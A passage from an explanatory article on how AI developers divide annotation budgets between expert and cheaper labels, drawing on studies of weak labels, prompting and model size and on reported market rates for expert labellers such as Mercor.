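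The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 correctly labelled examples that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small model before it labelled anything for the larger one. At $1 each, those examples would cost about twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model stands in for cheap human workers, who already know something about the subject. But a developer who wanted to copy the method with a small model would need another source of training data for it.

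### Prompts, selection and model size

Putting two examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 points at no extra cost. The quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot, but the quality of the labels on the two prompt examples hardly mattered, so those could be weak. The examples probably help by indicating the kind of task, which they can do even if their labels are wrong.

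Putting examples in the prompt also partly replaced the weak labels. With two examples in the prompt, spending $257 on good labels alone gave 73% accuracy, compared with 77% for the best mixture at the lower price. The results for good labels alone varied by about 10 points between runs, so the difference may be noise. Prompting without fine-tuning was best for a budget of $5, but its accuracy stayed at 58% however large the budget was.

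Mallen and Belrose also used the model to choose which cases should get good labels. After training it on the weak labels, they picked the cases to which it gave a probability closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but results varied by about as much between runs, and the method made no difference at the other budgets. It also requires an expert to be available between the two stages of training. A developer could reasonably ignore this method and try the prompt first.

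Model size may matter more than any of these refinements. In a separate test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's existing ability to answer them, but the same numbers brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Weak labels would not have been worth buying for it at any budget.

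Mallen and Belrose suggest several reasons why GPT-4o-mini may have needed so few labels. It may be a large model, and OpenAI's service may include improvements to the training procedure that they couldn't see. The Llama models had to learn a new output layer from scratch, whereas GPT-4o-mini kept its existing one. Its post-training may also have made exam questions particularly easy. They consider the overall pattern weak evidence that larger models still have a mixed regime, but at smaller budgets.

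If that is right, the table's dollar amounts are already out of date, because developers now start from much stronger models. The physician's 100 grades might be enough to leave the mixed regime. But a modern model has seen many examples of choosing the right answer to an exam question. It is less familiar with a physician's standard for when to reassure a worried patient, and may need more labels to learn it.

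An accuracy of 92% also doesn't mean that a model is reliable. Mallen and Belrose could not study accuracy above 99%, because the tests' own answers contain too many mistakes. They point out that good labels could matter more at that level, because they settle unusual cases, or less, if the model already represents the task clearly. A medical developer would need to know which of these is true.

### More realistic tests

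No published experiment seems to have bought labels from both experts and cheaper workers at market prices, trained a chatbot on different mixtures of these labels, and had experts judge the results. Work since 2024 covers parts of the problem.

Google's test on advertisements is the closest to real use. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a short summary of the work, describes a baseline model trained on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. For comparison, experts labelled 250–450 cases over five or six rounds, concentrating on those near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. After training on this smaller set, a model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55–65% better than the baseline. The "10,000x" in the title refers to Google's production systems; the reduction in this comparison was about 220- to 400-fold.

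This is an impressive result for so few labels, but it doesn't show that the labellers' expertise caused the improvement. The expert labels also covered better-chosen cases, so a fair test would have had crowdworkers label the same few hundred. Success was measured by agreement with experts, which favours a model trained on experts' labels. And a relative improvement of 60% could mean a rise from 0.25 to 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, in which case the model would still be poor.

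The advantage also depended on how well the experts agreed with each other. The technology site KOCPC reports that expert labels beat crowd labels only when their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, exceeded 0.8. Kappa compares the observed rate of disagreement with the rate expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement by chance)

HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. By chance they would have disagreed in about 35%, so their kappa was about 0.36. If Google's threshold applied to medicine, a few hundred grades from several physicians would not be consistent enough. A developer might get closer to the threshold by using one physician, if her own grades are consistent.

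Developers also have to choose between kinds of label. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) split a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and data for reinforcement learning or preference training. They tested five splits, from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, on mathematics, instruction-following, summarisation and helpfulness, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. For most tasks, 55–75% of the range of possible splits scored within 10% of the best. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so developers can save money by looking for a good split with a small model.

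A tolerance of 10% is generous, since it counts a score of 72 as nearly as good as 80. More importantly for small label sets, the team excluded budgets under 5,000 examples from this analysis because the results were too erratic. Earlier work they cite found that demonstrations are the better use of a budget when data is scarce, but their own results don't show how a developer should divide 100 labels.

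Another way to use cheap labels is to work out which annotators to trust. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns during fine-tuning which annotators are unreliable and gives their labels less weight. On one of its datasets, every method that used the raw labels got worse with longer training, presumably because the models memorised the mistakes. Weighting the labels could make a mixture of good and bad annotators more useful, but it needs enough labels from each annotator to tell which are reliable.

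### What developers buy now

Large AI companies now buy expert labels in bulk, so the usual contrast between a few experts and a crowd of cheap workers no longer describes the market well. Each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated data, according to a *Time* investigation cited in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), an article on a recruiting company's blog.

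Much of the reporting concerns Mercor, which supplies experts to these labs. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* states that Mercor's network had passed 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers by 2026. The company says it pays more than $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour. If all of that is hourly pay, it buys about 36,000 hours of work a day, enough for about 216,000 judgements at the physician's pace of ten minutes each.

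Dagens PS also gives hourly rates, most of them from Mercor's own advertisements and figures.

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Simple labelling tasks | $12–25 |
| Average for AI trainers | $31 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 |

Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, and it pays experts $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If both figures are accurate, labs pay roughly a third more than the experts receive. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

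Other platforms advertise very different rates for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, based on public job listings in late 2026, gives a median of $180 an hour for medicine and nursing at one platform and $37 at another. For law, medicine and finance together, among jobs open to US residents, the medians ranged from $24 to $300. Some of this gap must come from differences in the work and the required qualifications. Individual offers go higher, as EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported in October 2026.

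Cheaper work is still available. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour across all kinds of job, well below what Mercor offers doctors. Workers may earn less than advertised. Dagens PS mentions a company that promised Swedish-language labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as about €3.

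### Many labels from experts

A lab with $1 billion a year could in principle buy about 33 million physician judgements, if each took ten minutes and physicians were paid $180 an hour. It wouldn't have to choose between good labels and many labels, as Mallen and Belrose's hypothetical buyer did. It is more likely to be limited by the number of suitable experts, how quickly they can answer and how carefully they work.

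Experts in a large workforce don't necessarily label carefully. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* interviewed a communications expert who worked on a contract for a leading lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. Her account alone can't show how common such conditions are. Mint also reports that some of Mercor's contractors have been caught using AI to critique AI. A physician with two minutes per answer may well produce weaker labels than a conscientious non-expert with twenty, so a developer should specify the time per judgement as well as the qualification.

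The experts' work has also changed so that each hour contributes more to training. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, then correct the model's answers. A lab can use one problem for many training attempts. If each attempt at a hard programming task costs $0.10 to $1 in computing, and training uses 100 to 1,000 attempts, the computing costs $10 to $1,000 per task. It can then make sense to pay an expert several hundred dollars to write the task and its grading criteria well.

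The cheapest labels now come from models. Wang and colleagues estimate that a synthetic example costs about $0.001, compared with $0.50–1.00 for ordinary human annotation. The physician's label costs $30 at $180 an hour, or 30,000 times as much as the model's. At that ratio, a developer can buy as many model labels as the training can use. Whether they help depends on the mistakes that the model makes consistently. The budget question is then how best to use the expert's hours to find and correct those mistakes. RLTHF, for example, sent people the comparisons that its reward model flagged as doubtful.

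When only people can label the cases, a small developer must still choose between a few careful labels and many cheaper ones. The physician's 100 grades cost $3,000 at $180 an hour. An average AI trainer at $31 an hour could grade about 580 answers for the same money. If the physician is always right, then by the rough formula above the trainer is better value only if right more than about 71% of the time. That seems achievable for judging whether an answer is clear, but unlikely for judging whether a dose is safe for a small child. The developer could therefore split the grading of each answer, paying the physician only for the medical judgements and the trainer for the rest.

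The developer must also decide whether to ask several experts about the same case. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a framework for finding the best balance between the number of cases and the number of people who rate each one. For training, more cases usually win if mistakes are random. Three physicians who are each wrong 10% of the time provide labels worth 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 correct ones if they grade different answers. If they all grade the same answer, the majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time and is worth only 0.944² = 0.89 correct labels. For a test set, it may be worth paying for several opinions on some of the cases, because a single verdict can't show whether experts disagree.
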